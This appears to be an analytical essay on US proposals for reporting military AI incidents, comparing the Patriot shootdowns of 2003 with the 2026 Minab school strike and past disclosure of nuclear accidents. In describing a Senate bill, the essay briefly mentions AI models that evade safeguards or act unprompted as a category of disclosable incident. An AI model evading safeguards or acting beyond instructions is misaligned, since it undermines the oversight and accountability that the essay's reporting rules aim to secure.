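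Gillibrand's bill also treats AI that supports lethal targeting as *high-consequence*. An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve each such system in writing. Before approving it, the official would check, among other things, that it kept logs good enough for a later investigation. The people accountable for using the system would need procedures for sending anomalous outputs to someone else for review. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before the first deployment of each category of this AI.

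In October 2026 Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions, as Vincent reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). The secretary would have 180 days to write rules requiring these companies to disclose their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and any past cases where a model evaded safeguards or acted unprompted. Each company would have to certify at least every 90 days that its disclosures were still accurate and complete.

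The deadlines are again 72 hours for incidents such as the theft of model weights and seven days for serious vulnerabilities or worrying behavior. But the seven days start only when the company discovers that the problem is *material*, so a company that is slow to conclude this has longer to report.

Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Banks talked about adversaries stealing American technology and the need to stop insider threats. The bill fits Banks's concern better, because it would be more useful for catching a spy at an AI company than for catching a bad target recommendation. Its dollar threshold would probably exclude a small firm that had built a tool for one secret program. In the House in June, Representative Ronny Jackson offered the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which would direct the secretary to issue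 voluntary guidance on insider threats at AI companies.

### AI companies on classified networks

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The Pentagon left out Anthropic, with which it was in a dispute over restrictions on military use of the company's Claude models, according to Vincent. Use of AI on the most secret networks is likely to grow. Another section of the House bill calls for a plan to modernize the networks of special access programs, including their AI computing.

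It is unclear how much a company can see of its own model's failures on classified networks. On an ordinary commercial service, a developer can often examine what a user typed, how the model answered and what went wrong. On a classified network, the questions and answers may be secret. A few cleared engineers at the company might see much of this material, or the company might learn only what the Pentagon decides to send it.

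This matters because, in both Senate bills, a company's deadline starts when it discovers the problem. If the company never sees a bad output, its seven-day deadline never starts. The bills work better for flaws found in civilian use. A developer that learned from civilian customers that its model misread satellite images would have to warn the Pentagon if the flaw was serious enough.

Section 1501 comes closest to solving the problem. It requires the program to have a way to share logs, system data and model information when needed for analysis and response. The Pentagon could use this to send a developer the logs of a failure, although the text does not specify who gets access to what.

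### A hospital on the target list

In a hypothetical case, a military command and an allied air force both use a secret tool, built on one of the eight companies' models, that ranks buildings as possible targets from satellite images and intercepted messages. The tool ranks a building fourth on the command's list of 40. An analyst sees ambulances in the yard in a recent photograph. The building is a working hospital, which the laws of war protect, so the analyst deletes it from the list and nobody attacks it.

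| Text | Who must hear of it | By when | Anyone abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1501 | The Pentagon's designated official; the defense committees, perhaps only as one more in a yearly total | "Prompt", with no number of days; the next yearly report | No |
| Gillibrand's bill | The Armed Services committees, if the error counts as a covered incident; the Pentagon, if the company finds out | Seven days from the Pentagon's discovery; seven days from the company's | No |
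| Banks-Gillibrand bill | The Pentagon, if the company finds out and the error is material | Seven days from the company's discovery that it is material | No |

Section 1501 fits the case best. The definition depends on what could foreseeably have happened, and it is easy to foresee a tired analyst approving a list of 40 buildings without opening every photograph. The error would therefore count even if the system had worked as intended, which the tool's manager might argue on the grounds that the software only makes suggestions and people check them. It would also count if the tool's approved limits excluded protected sites.

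The next step depends on the cause, which may still be unknown. If the model confuses hospitals with barracks, every command that uses it has the same problem, and the official should treat the problem as department-wide. Use of the tool would then have to stop until the corrective measures were in place. If the official decided that one command had loaded an old map, the response could be local, and the command could use the tool again that night without a written plan. If the tool belonged to a special access program, the official would need access to that program just to read the report.

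It is doubtful that the error counts under Gillibrand's bill. The general test for concerning behavior is whether it poses a significant risk to national security or to the department's own "operations, personnel, or systems", and the hospital's patients are none of these. A lawyer could argue that bombing a hospital would badly damage the operation, but if the fault lay in an old map, the model's behavior might not be the issue. The secretary could settle the matter by declaring that the incident needed timely notice. If the error did count, the committees would have to hear of it by the following Monday.

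The Banks-Gillibrand bill would contribute least. The company would know nothing about the hospital unless somebody at the Pentagon told it. If it then decided that the error was material, it would have seven days to report the error back to the Pentagon.

The allied air force might keep using the tool without being warned. Section 1501 provides for the "dissemination of lessons learned, as appropriate", and the Pentagon could decide that an ally should receive them. Gillibrand's bill lets the secretary forward company reports to other federal departments, which could include the State Department. Neither provision requires anyone to consider whether an ally needs to know, and any warning would still have to go through foreign disclosure review. The government of the country where the hospital stands is even less likely to be told, since telling it would reveal that American forces were choosing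 targets there.

### Contractors' objections

Contractors have reason to worry about how much they would have to report. Wiley called section 1501's definitions "incredibly broad" and complained that they depend on "harms" the text does not define. An AI tool that drafts purchase orders could arguably meet those definitions if it became less reliable after an update.

Supporters can reply that near misses go unrecorded today because triggers are narrow, and that the official can send small matters back for a local response. The first point is a good argument for covering near misses, but sending matters back does not prevent too many reports, since the sorting happens only after somebody has written one. Gillibrand's bill handles this better by giving the secretary 90 days to issue guidance with examples of reportable incidents. Section 1501 could use similar guidance, especially because,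 as Wiley pointed out, it is unclear who may have to report.

The firm also doubted that the promise not to punish anyone on the basis of a report "alone" would reassure contractors. The word is there because a supplier that knowingly delivered a dangerous model should not escape the consequences by reporting it first. But an official could still justify a punishment by citing the report together with some other complaint. The safety privilege for military accidents goes further because it protects the testimony itself. Section 1501's ban on retaliation protects the person who reports, but it does not stop the department from using the contents of the report as evidence. The ban is also aimed at the department, so an engineer whose own employer retaliated might have to rely on other laws.

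Wiley's most serious warning was that companies might hesitate to show the government unfinished models if every weakness became reportable. Military testers would then see new models later, when faults are harder to fix. A clear exemption for early prototypes might reduce the problem, but it would also hide some of the failures testers most need to know about.

The best reply to the contractors is that the Pentagon is putting new models into use faster than it can assess them. Last year's NDAA ordered an assessment of the department's major AI systems, but Basumallik and colleagues note that it isn't due until January 2028. It also covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, and many special access programs may have fewer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in his January 2026 AI strategy that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect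 alignment". The House bill itself is meant to make new commercial models available on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms within 30 days of public release. If the department accepts more risk before deploying a model, it has more need for a record of what happens afterward.

The industry supports some such duties. BSA, a trade association for software companies, supported a different section of the House bill that would require contractors to have a policy for receiving reports of security vulnerabilities. It also supported the section on rapid deployment.

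### The December compromise

The full House Armed Services Committee kept the incident program and renumbered it section 1502 when it sent the bill to the House floor in June. The House had passed its NDAA by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

The cyber and AI title of the Senate committee's bill, *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (2026), lists no incident program, so the House's negotiators had to persuade the senators to accept one. The title does include a section called "Insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors", which closely matches the subject of the bill that Banks and Gillibrand promoted in October.

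The negotiations produced the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8. Whether the incident program survived in it is unconfirmed. The treatment of the subcommittee's other proposals is only weak evidence. The compromise kept sections on a directory of test ranges and on protecting weapons from cyberattack. But a section that would have had an under secretary certify whether research budgets were adequate changed from budget "certification" to budget "guidance". The incident program could have similarly lost its compulsory steps while keeping its name.

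To settle the question, one would check Title XV of the compromise (if the negotiators kept the House's numbering) and the joint explanatory statement, where negotiators normally explain what they did with each chamber's proposals. When they drop a requirement, they sometimes ask the Pentagon for a briefing on the subject instead. On December 8 the compromise still needed the approval of both chambers and the president's signature.

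## Two investigations of computer-aided targeting: Patriot in 2003 and Minab in 2026

In 2003 American air-defense crews shot down two friendly jets that their computers had classified as missiles. In 2026 a missile strike destroyed a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of an American and Israeli air campaign in which American planners used AI to help choose targets. Britain, whose airmen died in the first shootdown, published an account of it just under 14 months later. The Pentagon had published no findings about Minab by late November 2026, nearly nine months after the strike.

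Patriot is an American system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. In 2003, its computers applied rules that engineers had programmed, whereas much of today's AI learns from data. Patriot is still a useful precedent because its crews had to decide very quickly whether to believe a label on a screen.

### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The pilot was Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main and the navigator was Flight Lieutenant David Williams. They had followed the published procedures for speed and height and had just begun their descent, at about 18,000 feet.

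A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. Their equipment sent the track an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defense, and both airmen died instantly, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the RAF board of inquiry's findings.

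Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles partly by how they flew. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them very broad. The Tornado met them as it descended toward its own airfield. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that if the crew had held their fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practiced recognizing generic threats, with little attention to false alarms.

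The electronic challenge is called *identification friend or foe* (IFF), and it works in several modes. Mode 4 is encrypted, while Mode 1 is a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The battery could send Mode 4 challenges but had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The Tornado's IFF was faulty. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission.

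The most likely cause was a loss of power that produced no warning in the cockpit. Crews had a procedure for flying with a broken IFF, but they could follow it only if they knew it was broken. If the power failure disabled every mode, the missing Mode 1 codes probably made no difference that night. The board still counted them as a contributory factor because they had made an accident more likely.

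The battery was also operating "autonomously", which the board used to mean largely cut off from headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighboring battery. The crew therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought this picture would have made them more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

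The board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side, though the Patriot crew had complied with their rules of engagement. An inquiry that looked only for misconduct could have missed most of these factors.

### The Navy F/A-18

On April 2, ten days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The computer had apparently misclassified his jet as a ballistic missile, rather than as an anti-radiation missile as in the Tornado's case. Tightening the criteria for anti-radiation missiles would therefore not have been enough to protect White.

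The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the defense secretary, set up a task force to study Patriot's performance in Iraq. From August 2003 to June 2004, the task force examined both shootdowns and a third incident, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. It judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot batteries fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none of the missiles did any damage. The task force also found three serious shortfalls.

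First, Mode 4 identification had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The task force was "puzzled" that nobody had been determined enough to fix it properly. A reader of the British summary alone might have blamed one faulty aircraft, because that battery's Mode 4 equipment was working. The American summary showed that the weakness was general. A crew's failure to identify a friendly jet in an exercise is a near miss, or close to one. The armed forces had many such warnings before the war and did not act on them effectively. A better reporting system would not necessarily have changed that.

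Second, the air-defense systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the war in Iraq involved few missiles and many friendly aircraft. In 30 days there were nine engagements of enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. The task force estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even an error rate of one in a million would be enough to endanger several aircraft. The task force recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

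The task force's public summary has no step-by-step account of White's death. It cautions that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

### What the two governments published

On May 14, 2004, defense minister Caplin (2004) placed the British summary in the House of Commons library and told Parliament its main findings. The summary is six pages long and written in plain language. It omits the battery's identity and the numerical limits Patriot used to distinguish missiles from aircraft, but a reader can still follow how the accident happened and what the RAF planned to change. For example, the head of RAF Strike Command wanted an IFF check for every aircraft after takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

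The American account took longer. The task force finished in June 2004, but its report was still awaiting approval for release in January 2005, according to the Defense Science Board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005). The public summary is dated that month, about 22 months after the Tornado was lost. It has three pages of findings and recommendations, and the full report is classified.

Even so, the Pentagon publicly admitted a weakness in a weapon it was still using. The Arms Control Association noted at the time that American forces in South Korea had Patriots too. The summary did not explain how an enemy could exploit the weakness, so the admission probably did little harm.

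Britain learned much more than either government published. The RAF board and US Army investigators worked in parallel and shared information openly. The British had the wreckage and the flight recorder, and could read witness statements from American personnel. The Ministry of Defence acknowledged that it could not have established the events as accurately without the US Army's help. Only the Americans could have explained some of the most important facts, such as what the crew saw on the screen and why their communications equipment was missing.

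Britain was also well placed to ask the Americans about the repairs. An RAF two-star officer served on the team running the air campaign, and British liaison officers worked at US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. The board recommended that those liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did after the American report came out, and that two American investigating boards receive the full British report. The first recommendation suggests that Britain could not assume it would hear about the repairs.

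### The strike on Minab

The strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School around 10:45 a.m. on February 28, 2026, according to the provincial governor. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian officials say more than 175 children and teachers died. The school was beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

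Strong public evidence indicates that the missile was American. Journalists verified video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighboring base, and the United States was the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks, as Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. President Donald Trump nevertheless blamed Iran in March, and on June 24 he said, "I don't think it was us."

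Anonymous officials have contradicted him. Reuters reported on March 5 that an initial military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible. A week later, according to Michigan Public (2026), an official told NPR that the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation because a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. Another official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. The Pentagon has confirmed that it is investigating, but the government has not formally accepted responsibility.

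The role of AI is less certain. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, throughout the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many people were working at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before.

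Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. The Pentagon has not confirmed this.

### Old data, ignored warnings or too much trust in AI

The best-supported explanation is outdated intelligence. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, citing people briefed on the preliminary findings, reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled the building a military target in information it passed to Central Command. The site had once been part of the base.

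Bloomberg published the most detailed account in September, based on what officials involved in the unreleased review said. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, relays its main points. Walls apparently separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst reportedly noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. If that is right, a correct report existed for about seven years without reaching the people choosing targets.

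The school also had a website. But Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, testified in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. His testimony is hard to reconcile with reports that walls had long separated the school from the base, and a published finding could resolve the discrepancy.

A second explanation is that officials ignored warnings. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials disregarded them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said this contributed directly to the strike.

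The third explanation is that staff relied too much on AI. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the unreleased review named reliance on Maven as a contributing cause, along with old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg report, Maven helped staff do hours of work on target lists in minutes. Some at Central Command expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

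CNN's sources said people overrode a warning, while Bloomberg's said people relied on getting a warning that never came. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in a system other than Maven, or if they were a general notice about old data that did not mention Minab. If officers overrode alerts, the Pentagon could help prevent a repeat by requiring a second person to approve each override. If staff misunderstood what Maven checks, it needs to change the software or the training. The system's logs would probably show which account is closer to the truth.

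In March, early in the investigation, officials told The New York Times that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably a common human one. Leaks in September attributed a larger role to AI. Neither account is an official finding.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, briefed the Patriot task force in 2003 and 2004 as an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses. In November 2026 he told Newsweek that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). On this view, old data and over-reliance on AI contribute to the same failure, since a wrong label does more damage when software passes it along faster than people can check it.

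It is therefore uncertain whether Minab was an AI incident as defined here. If Maven led people to approve a target that they would otherwise have questioned, it helped cause unintended harm. If it only displayed a wrong label that everyone would have accepted anyway, the incident was mainly an intelligence failure. In either case, the mishap rules might not cover the strike, because whoever fired the missile may have hit the building they aimed at.

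### Palantir and Anthropic

According to Erfan, Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But after the strike, the company added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed.

This later improvement suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it does not prove an earlier fault. Whether Maven should have had it in February depends partly on what the Pentagon had ordered. Lewis told Newsweek that armed forces rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm in AI tools, "so they don't get them". By November Palantir was promoting its work on civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

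Maven also uses Anthropic's Claude. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He told Bloomberg that Anthropic had no access that would show exactly how the military had used its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026). He also said he thought the military had obeyed the company's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objected that nobody can know this without knowing how the model was used.

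The objection is fair, and it applies to other outsiders too. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision at Minab. That is plausible, but it is not a finding. Even if it were confirmed, we still wouldn't know how much the person had checked.

### The unreleased findings

According to Egypt Independent, the Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command and has not released the general's name. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end".

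On July 13 more than two dozen Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, demanded an unclassified account and a plan to prevent a repeat. They gave the administration a week. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was "ongoing" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had still not released any findings by November 26.

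Appointing an outside general was a sensible way to protect the investigation's independence. But if the members of Congress are right, the command that ran the air campaign also decides when anyone else can read the findings.

### Why the outcomes differ

| Question | Patriot shootdowns | Minab strike |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered the inquiry? | The deaths of three coalition aircrew | The deaths of more than 150 people at a school |
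| Who recorded the event? | The US military and, for the Tornado, the RAF | The US military |
| Who reviewed it? | A British board, several US investigations and an outside expert panel | An unnamed US general from outside Central Command |
| Who abroad learned the details? | Britain, during the investigation | No foreign government, as far as the public record shows |
| How late, and in how much detail? | British summary in just under 14 months; US summary in about 22 | No official findings in nearly nine months; leaks from the first week |

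Nine months after the Tornado's loss, Britain had not published its summary either, and Minab will not reach the 14-month mark until late April 2027, so the timing is less damning so far than it looks. The cases differ more clearly in how soon the governments admitted the basic fact. In 2003, officials acknowledged within about a day that a Patriot had probably hit the Tornado.

The public learned much of what it did about Patriot because Britain was an American ally. Britain had lost its own airmen, had its own investigators and could publish without waiting for Washington. Its public account of the Tornado's loss was more detailed than the American one. Iran can examine the ruins of the school and missile fragments, but it can't interview American planners or read Maven's logs.

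But a government can disclose such an incident even when the other country is an adversary. Iran was already an adversary of the United States in 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The United States admitted the shootdown the same day and published an edited version of its inquiry within seven weeks.

Public pressure does not explain the difference well. The strike on the school killed far more people than the Patriot shootdowns, and it led to a letter from Democratic senators, a UN inquiry and months of news coverage. The Tornado crew's families asked the British government not to release details beyond the published summary. Public pressure may matter less than the power to compel an answer, which the senators lacked because their party was in the minority. The Republicans' defeats in the November midterm elections could change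 that, since the majority party controls committee hearings and subpoenas.

The Minab strike was technically harder to investigate, which explains some of the delay. The RAF was investigating one missile launch by one battery and had the aircraft's flight recorder. At Minab, investigators had to trace many years of a label's history through several agencies and databases, then work out how a crowded headquarters had used it. That is a good reason to take time over the causes, but a poor reason for not saying whose missile it was if officials knew within hours or days. The Patriot task force published its main findings while admitting that it could not determine every cause.

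The political damage from an admission probably explains more of the silence. Confirming American responsibility would contradict the president, and the UN mission has cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The war is also continuing, so an account of how Maven missed a school might help Iran disguise military sites. That risk could justify withholding details about the software, but hardly the fact that the missile was American. The evidence doesn't show how much each motive matters, because the officials who could release the report have publicly explained the delay only by saying that the investigation is complex and unfinished.

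## How the United States disclosed its nuclear weapons accidents

Nuclear weapons are among the American military's most closely guarded possessions, but the Pentagon has had rules for telling the public about accidents with them since at least 1967. It also has a system for reporting an accident to the White House within minutes. The engineers who studied the accidents of the 1960s wrote frankly about them in secret reports. The public and the countries where bombs fell heard much less, and some of it was untrue.

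### Code words and deadlines

The armed forces sort nuclear events by code word so that a command post knows immediately how far up the chain of command to send a report. The definitions below come from the U.S. Air Force's *Operational Reporting (OPREP)* (2018), a manual that the service replaced in July 2026. The Department of the Air Force's *Operational Reporting* (2026), the new version, keeps the five-minute and 15-minute deadlines but leaves the full list of code words to a manual for all the services.

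| Code word | Trigger | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Nucflash | An event that could create a risk of nuclear war, such as a possible accidental nuclear explosion or an unauthorized flight by a nuclear-capable aircraft that could reach another nuclear power | 5 minutes |
| Broken Arrow | An accident with a US nuclear weapon that does not create a risk of war: an explosion, a fire, radioactive contamination, a jettisoned weapon or a danger to the public | 15 minutes |
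| Empty Quiver | The seizure, theft or loss of a US nuclear weapon | 15 minutes |
| Bent Spear | Any other significant incident involving a US nuclear weapon | 15 minutes |
| Faded Giant | An accident with a reactor or radioactive material | 15 minutes |

A written report follows within an hour of the incident. Commanders may not delay the first message to gather more facts, and under the 2018 manual they had to leave out speculation about causes or blame. A Department of Defense instruction requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to notify the defense secretary and the White House immediately of any nuclear weapon incident, partly so that the United States can meet its duty to notify Moscow under a 1971 agreement.

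Unlike the ordinary mishap rules, Bent Spear makes some near misses reportable. It has no dollar threshold and does not depend on an injury.

The Air Force has a separate report, called Crescent Edge, for special access programs. A program's managers decide whether an event deserves higher-level attention. If it does, they report it by voice call, giving a name, an office and telephone numbers, but not the program's name or any detail of what happened. If a secret AI-guided drone went astray, the duty officer who took the call might therefore learn only whom to telephone. The instruction's table of deadlines doesn't include Crescent Edge.

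### Neither confirm nor deny

*Neither confirm nor deny* is the policy of refusing to say whether nuclear weapons are at a particular place. The Department of Defense's current rules, in Instruction 5230.16, *Public Affairs Guidance for Nuclear Weapon and Radiological Material Incidents* (2023), require officials to answer questions about a weapon's location with a set sentence, "even when such location is thought to be known or obvious". The policy's stated aims are to deny useful information to enemies, strengthen deterrence and protect the weapons from sabotage and terrorism.

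The instruction has exceptions, because officials cannot sensibly evacuate a town while refusing to identify the hazard. The officer in charge of the response must confirm that a weapon is present if the public is or may be in danger from it. The officer may also confirm or deny its presence to reduce widespread alarm.

After an accident overseas, the Pentagon's public affairs chief or the regional commander may, but need not, confirm for public safety that a weapon is present, if the foreign government agrees. Public authorities must still be notified if people are in danger, but those authorities may be the ones who want the accident kept secret.

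The previous version, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear-Radiological Incident Public Affairs (PA) Guidance* (2015), expressly limited the duty to confirm to accidents in the United States, its territories and its possessions. The 2023 text dropped that limit but kept the separate paragraph on foreign accidents, so it is unclear whether the duty to confirm or that paragraph applies if a bomb burns near a foreign village and the host government objects to an announcement.

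The host country has a fair case for having a say, because the accident is on its territory and an announcement could expose a basing arrangement that it has reasons to hide. But the people who live near the crash have no part in that decision, and in 1966 their government did not want them to know.

### Palomares, Spain, 1966

In the 1960s the US Air Force kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On January 17, 1966, one of these bombers, a B-52, collided with a refueling tanker above Palomares, a farming village on Spain's southern coast. Seven airmen died. The B-52 was carrying four hydrogen bombs. The conventional explosives in two of them went off on impact with the ground, scattering plutonium over the area. A third landed largely intact, and the fourth fell into the Mediterranean.

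Spain was then a dictatorship under Francisco Franco. Its government knew about the bombs and asked the Americans to avoid the nuclear side of the story, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Within days the Air Force admitted that the bomber had carried unarmed nuclear weapons. But one was missing, and a fleet searched the sea for it for weeks while press officers referred to "the thing that is not a bomb". The United States did not publicly acknowledge that it was missing until early March.

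An American diplomat on the scene thought this was foolish. In an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, he recalls telling the admiral in charge of the search that nothing there was classified "other than that bomb down there". The admiral still did not want to deal with reporters. Communist stations were broadcasting their own version to the villagers, and many people elsewhere got their idea of the search from *Thunderball*, the James Bond film then in cinemas, in which the villains hide stolen nuclear bombs underwater. The diplomat repeatedly sent cables asking for a more realistic press policy.

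The Navy recovered the bomb in April and let journalists photograph it. The weeks of evasion seem to have protected little, since the Soviet Union could follow the search in the newspapers and the villagers could see men in protective clothing testing their fields.

The health effects took much longer to come out. The Air Force had bused low-ranking troops to the clean-up, including cooks, grocery clerks and members of its band, according to History News Network's *Decades Later, Sickness Among Airmen After a Hydrogen Bomb Accident*. Some later fell ill and blamed the plutonium. Some of the soil also remained contaminated, and in 2015, nearly half a century after the crash, the American and Spanish governments signed a statement of intent to remove more of it.

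### Thule, Greenland, 1968

On January 21, 1968, a fire broke out aboard another B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs over Greenland, a Danish territory. Six of the seven crew members survived. The bomber crashed with no one aboard on sea ice about seven miles from the American air base at Thule, and the conventional explosives in all four bombs went off and spread radioactive debris, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the crash.

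The Pentagon announced the next day that the aircraft had carried unarmed nuclear weapons. This disclosure was faster than the one after Palomares, but it put the Danish government in a difficult position. Denmark banned nuclear weapons from its territory and was about to hold a national election. Within hours, the foreign minister declared that there were no nuclear weapons in Greenland and that his government assumed no American aircraft carried them over the island. Prime Minister Jens Otto Krag went further and said there could be no such flights.

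American officials knew that the nuclear-armed bomber that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 had been circling above the base on a secret mission to watch its early-warning radar. If the radar went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether an attack was the cause. *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* reports that the American embassy in Copenhagen advised Washington to stress that the plane had been "diverted" to Thule. The American and Danish governments then told the public that the plane had gone there only because of the emergency.

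U.S. officials later told Denmark more in private. John Leddy, the assistant secretary of state for European affairs, first told the Danish ambassador, Torben Ronne, that the United States would not discuss flight routes in public. On January 27, six days after the crash, Leddy gave Ronne a top-secret note and suggested that he pass it only to Krag.

The note, the State Department's *Informal Record of Remarks*, concerned a meeting in November 1957. The American ambassador had asked an earlier prime minister, H. C. Hansen, whether Denmark wanted to be told before the United States placed nuclear weapons in Greenland. Hansen answered in writing that the Americans had submitted no concrete plan and had not asked for Denmark's view, so he had no need to comment. The US government took this answer as permission. Hansen had called it personal and highly secret, and allowed one copy for each side.

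Ronne had headed NATO and military affairs at the Danish foreign ministry from 1957 to 1962 and had never heard of this understanding. Neither the State Department nor the US embassy in Copenhagen could find the American copy of Hansen's answer. Both governments had been relying on a document that almost none of their officials knew about or could produce. Officials who would have to plan for a crash can make little use of a warning given secretly to a prime minister.

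The note also misleadingly described nuclear flights over Greenland as occurring "from time to time". Declassified records show that they had been daily from 1961 until the crash (Kristensen, 2004, *Denmark's Thulegate*).

On January 28 Krag's government asked Washington to approve a statement that would mention its contacts with the Americans and deny that nuclear weapons were in Greenland or flew over it. Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused to let the statement associate the United States with the denial. He argued that if Washington confirmed the facts for one country, others might demand the same, and their demands could weaken the nuclear deterrent. This is the best argument for neither confirming nor denying, since silence reveals nothing only if officials apply it everywhere. Rusk instead offered wording for Denmark to issue by itself. The wording was in the present tense, and according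 to the Americans, the flights had stopped by then.

In May the two governments exchanged secret notes in which the United States promised not to store nuclear weapons in Greenland, or fly them over it, without Danish consent. Leddy's *Briefing Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs* records, however, that the Danes were "on notice" that American bombers might fly over without asking if a grave and sudden threat left no time to consult. The Danish foreign ministry's public statement, which the State Department reprints, does not mention this exception.

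Denmark had more success with the wreckage. The Americans wanted to leave it in place, but Danish scientists insisted on its removal, and Washington gave way because the future of the base was probably at stake, according to *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026). Records in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland* (2025) show that a Danish official had told the Americans not to "dump your garbage in someone else's doorway".

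As part of the clean-up, American crews searched the seabed that summer for a missing piece of one bomb, probably a uranium component the size of a marshal's baton, and never found it. The BBC reported in 2008 that, according to an American document, staff were not to tell foreigners the search's purpose and were to describe it to the Danes as a survey of the bottom. The BBC also suggested that a whole bomb might be missing, but the Danish scholar Svend Aage Christensen has argued against that, and the National Security Archive finds his case convincing.

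In the 1990s, researchers used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain American records that contradicted the earlier account of the flights. In June 1995 the Danish government confirmed the flights, blamed Hansen, who had died long before, and concluded that the Americans had acted in good faith. Its foreign minister told reporters that no nuclear weapons had ever been on the ground in Greenland. A few days later, the United States disclosed in a letter that it had kept four bombs at Thule for about eight months in 1958 and 48 air-defense weapons there from 1959 to 1965.

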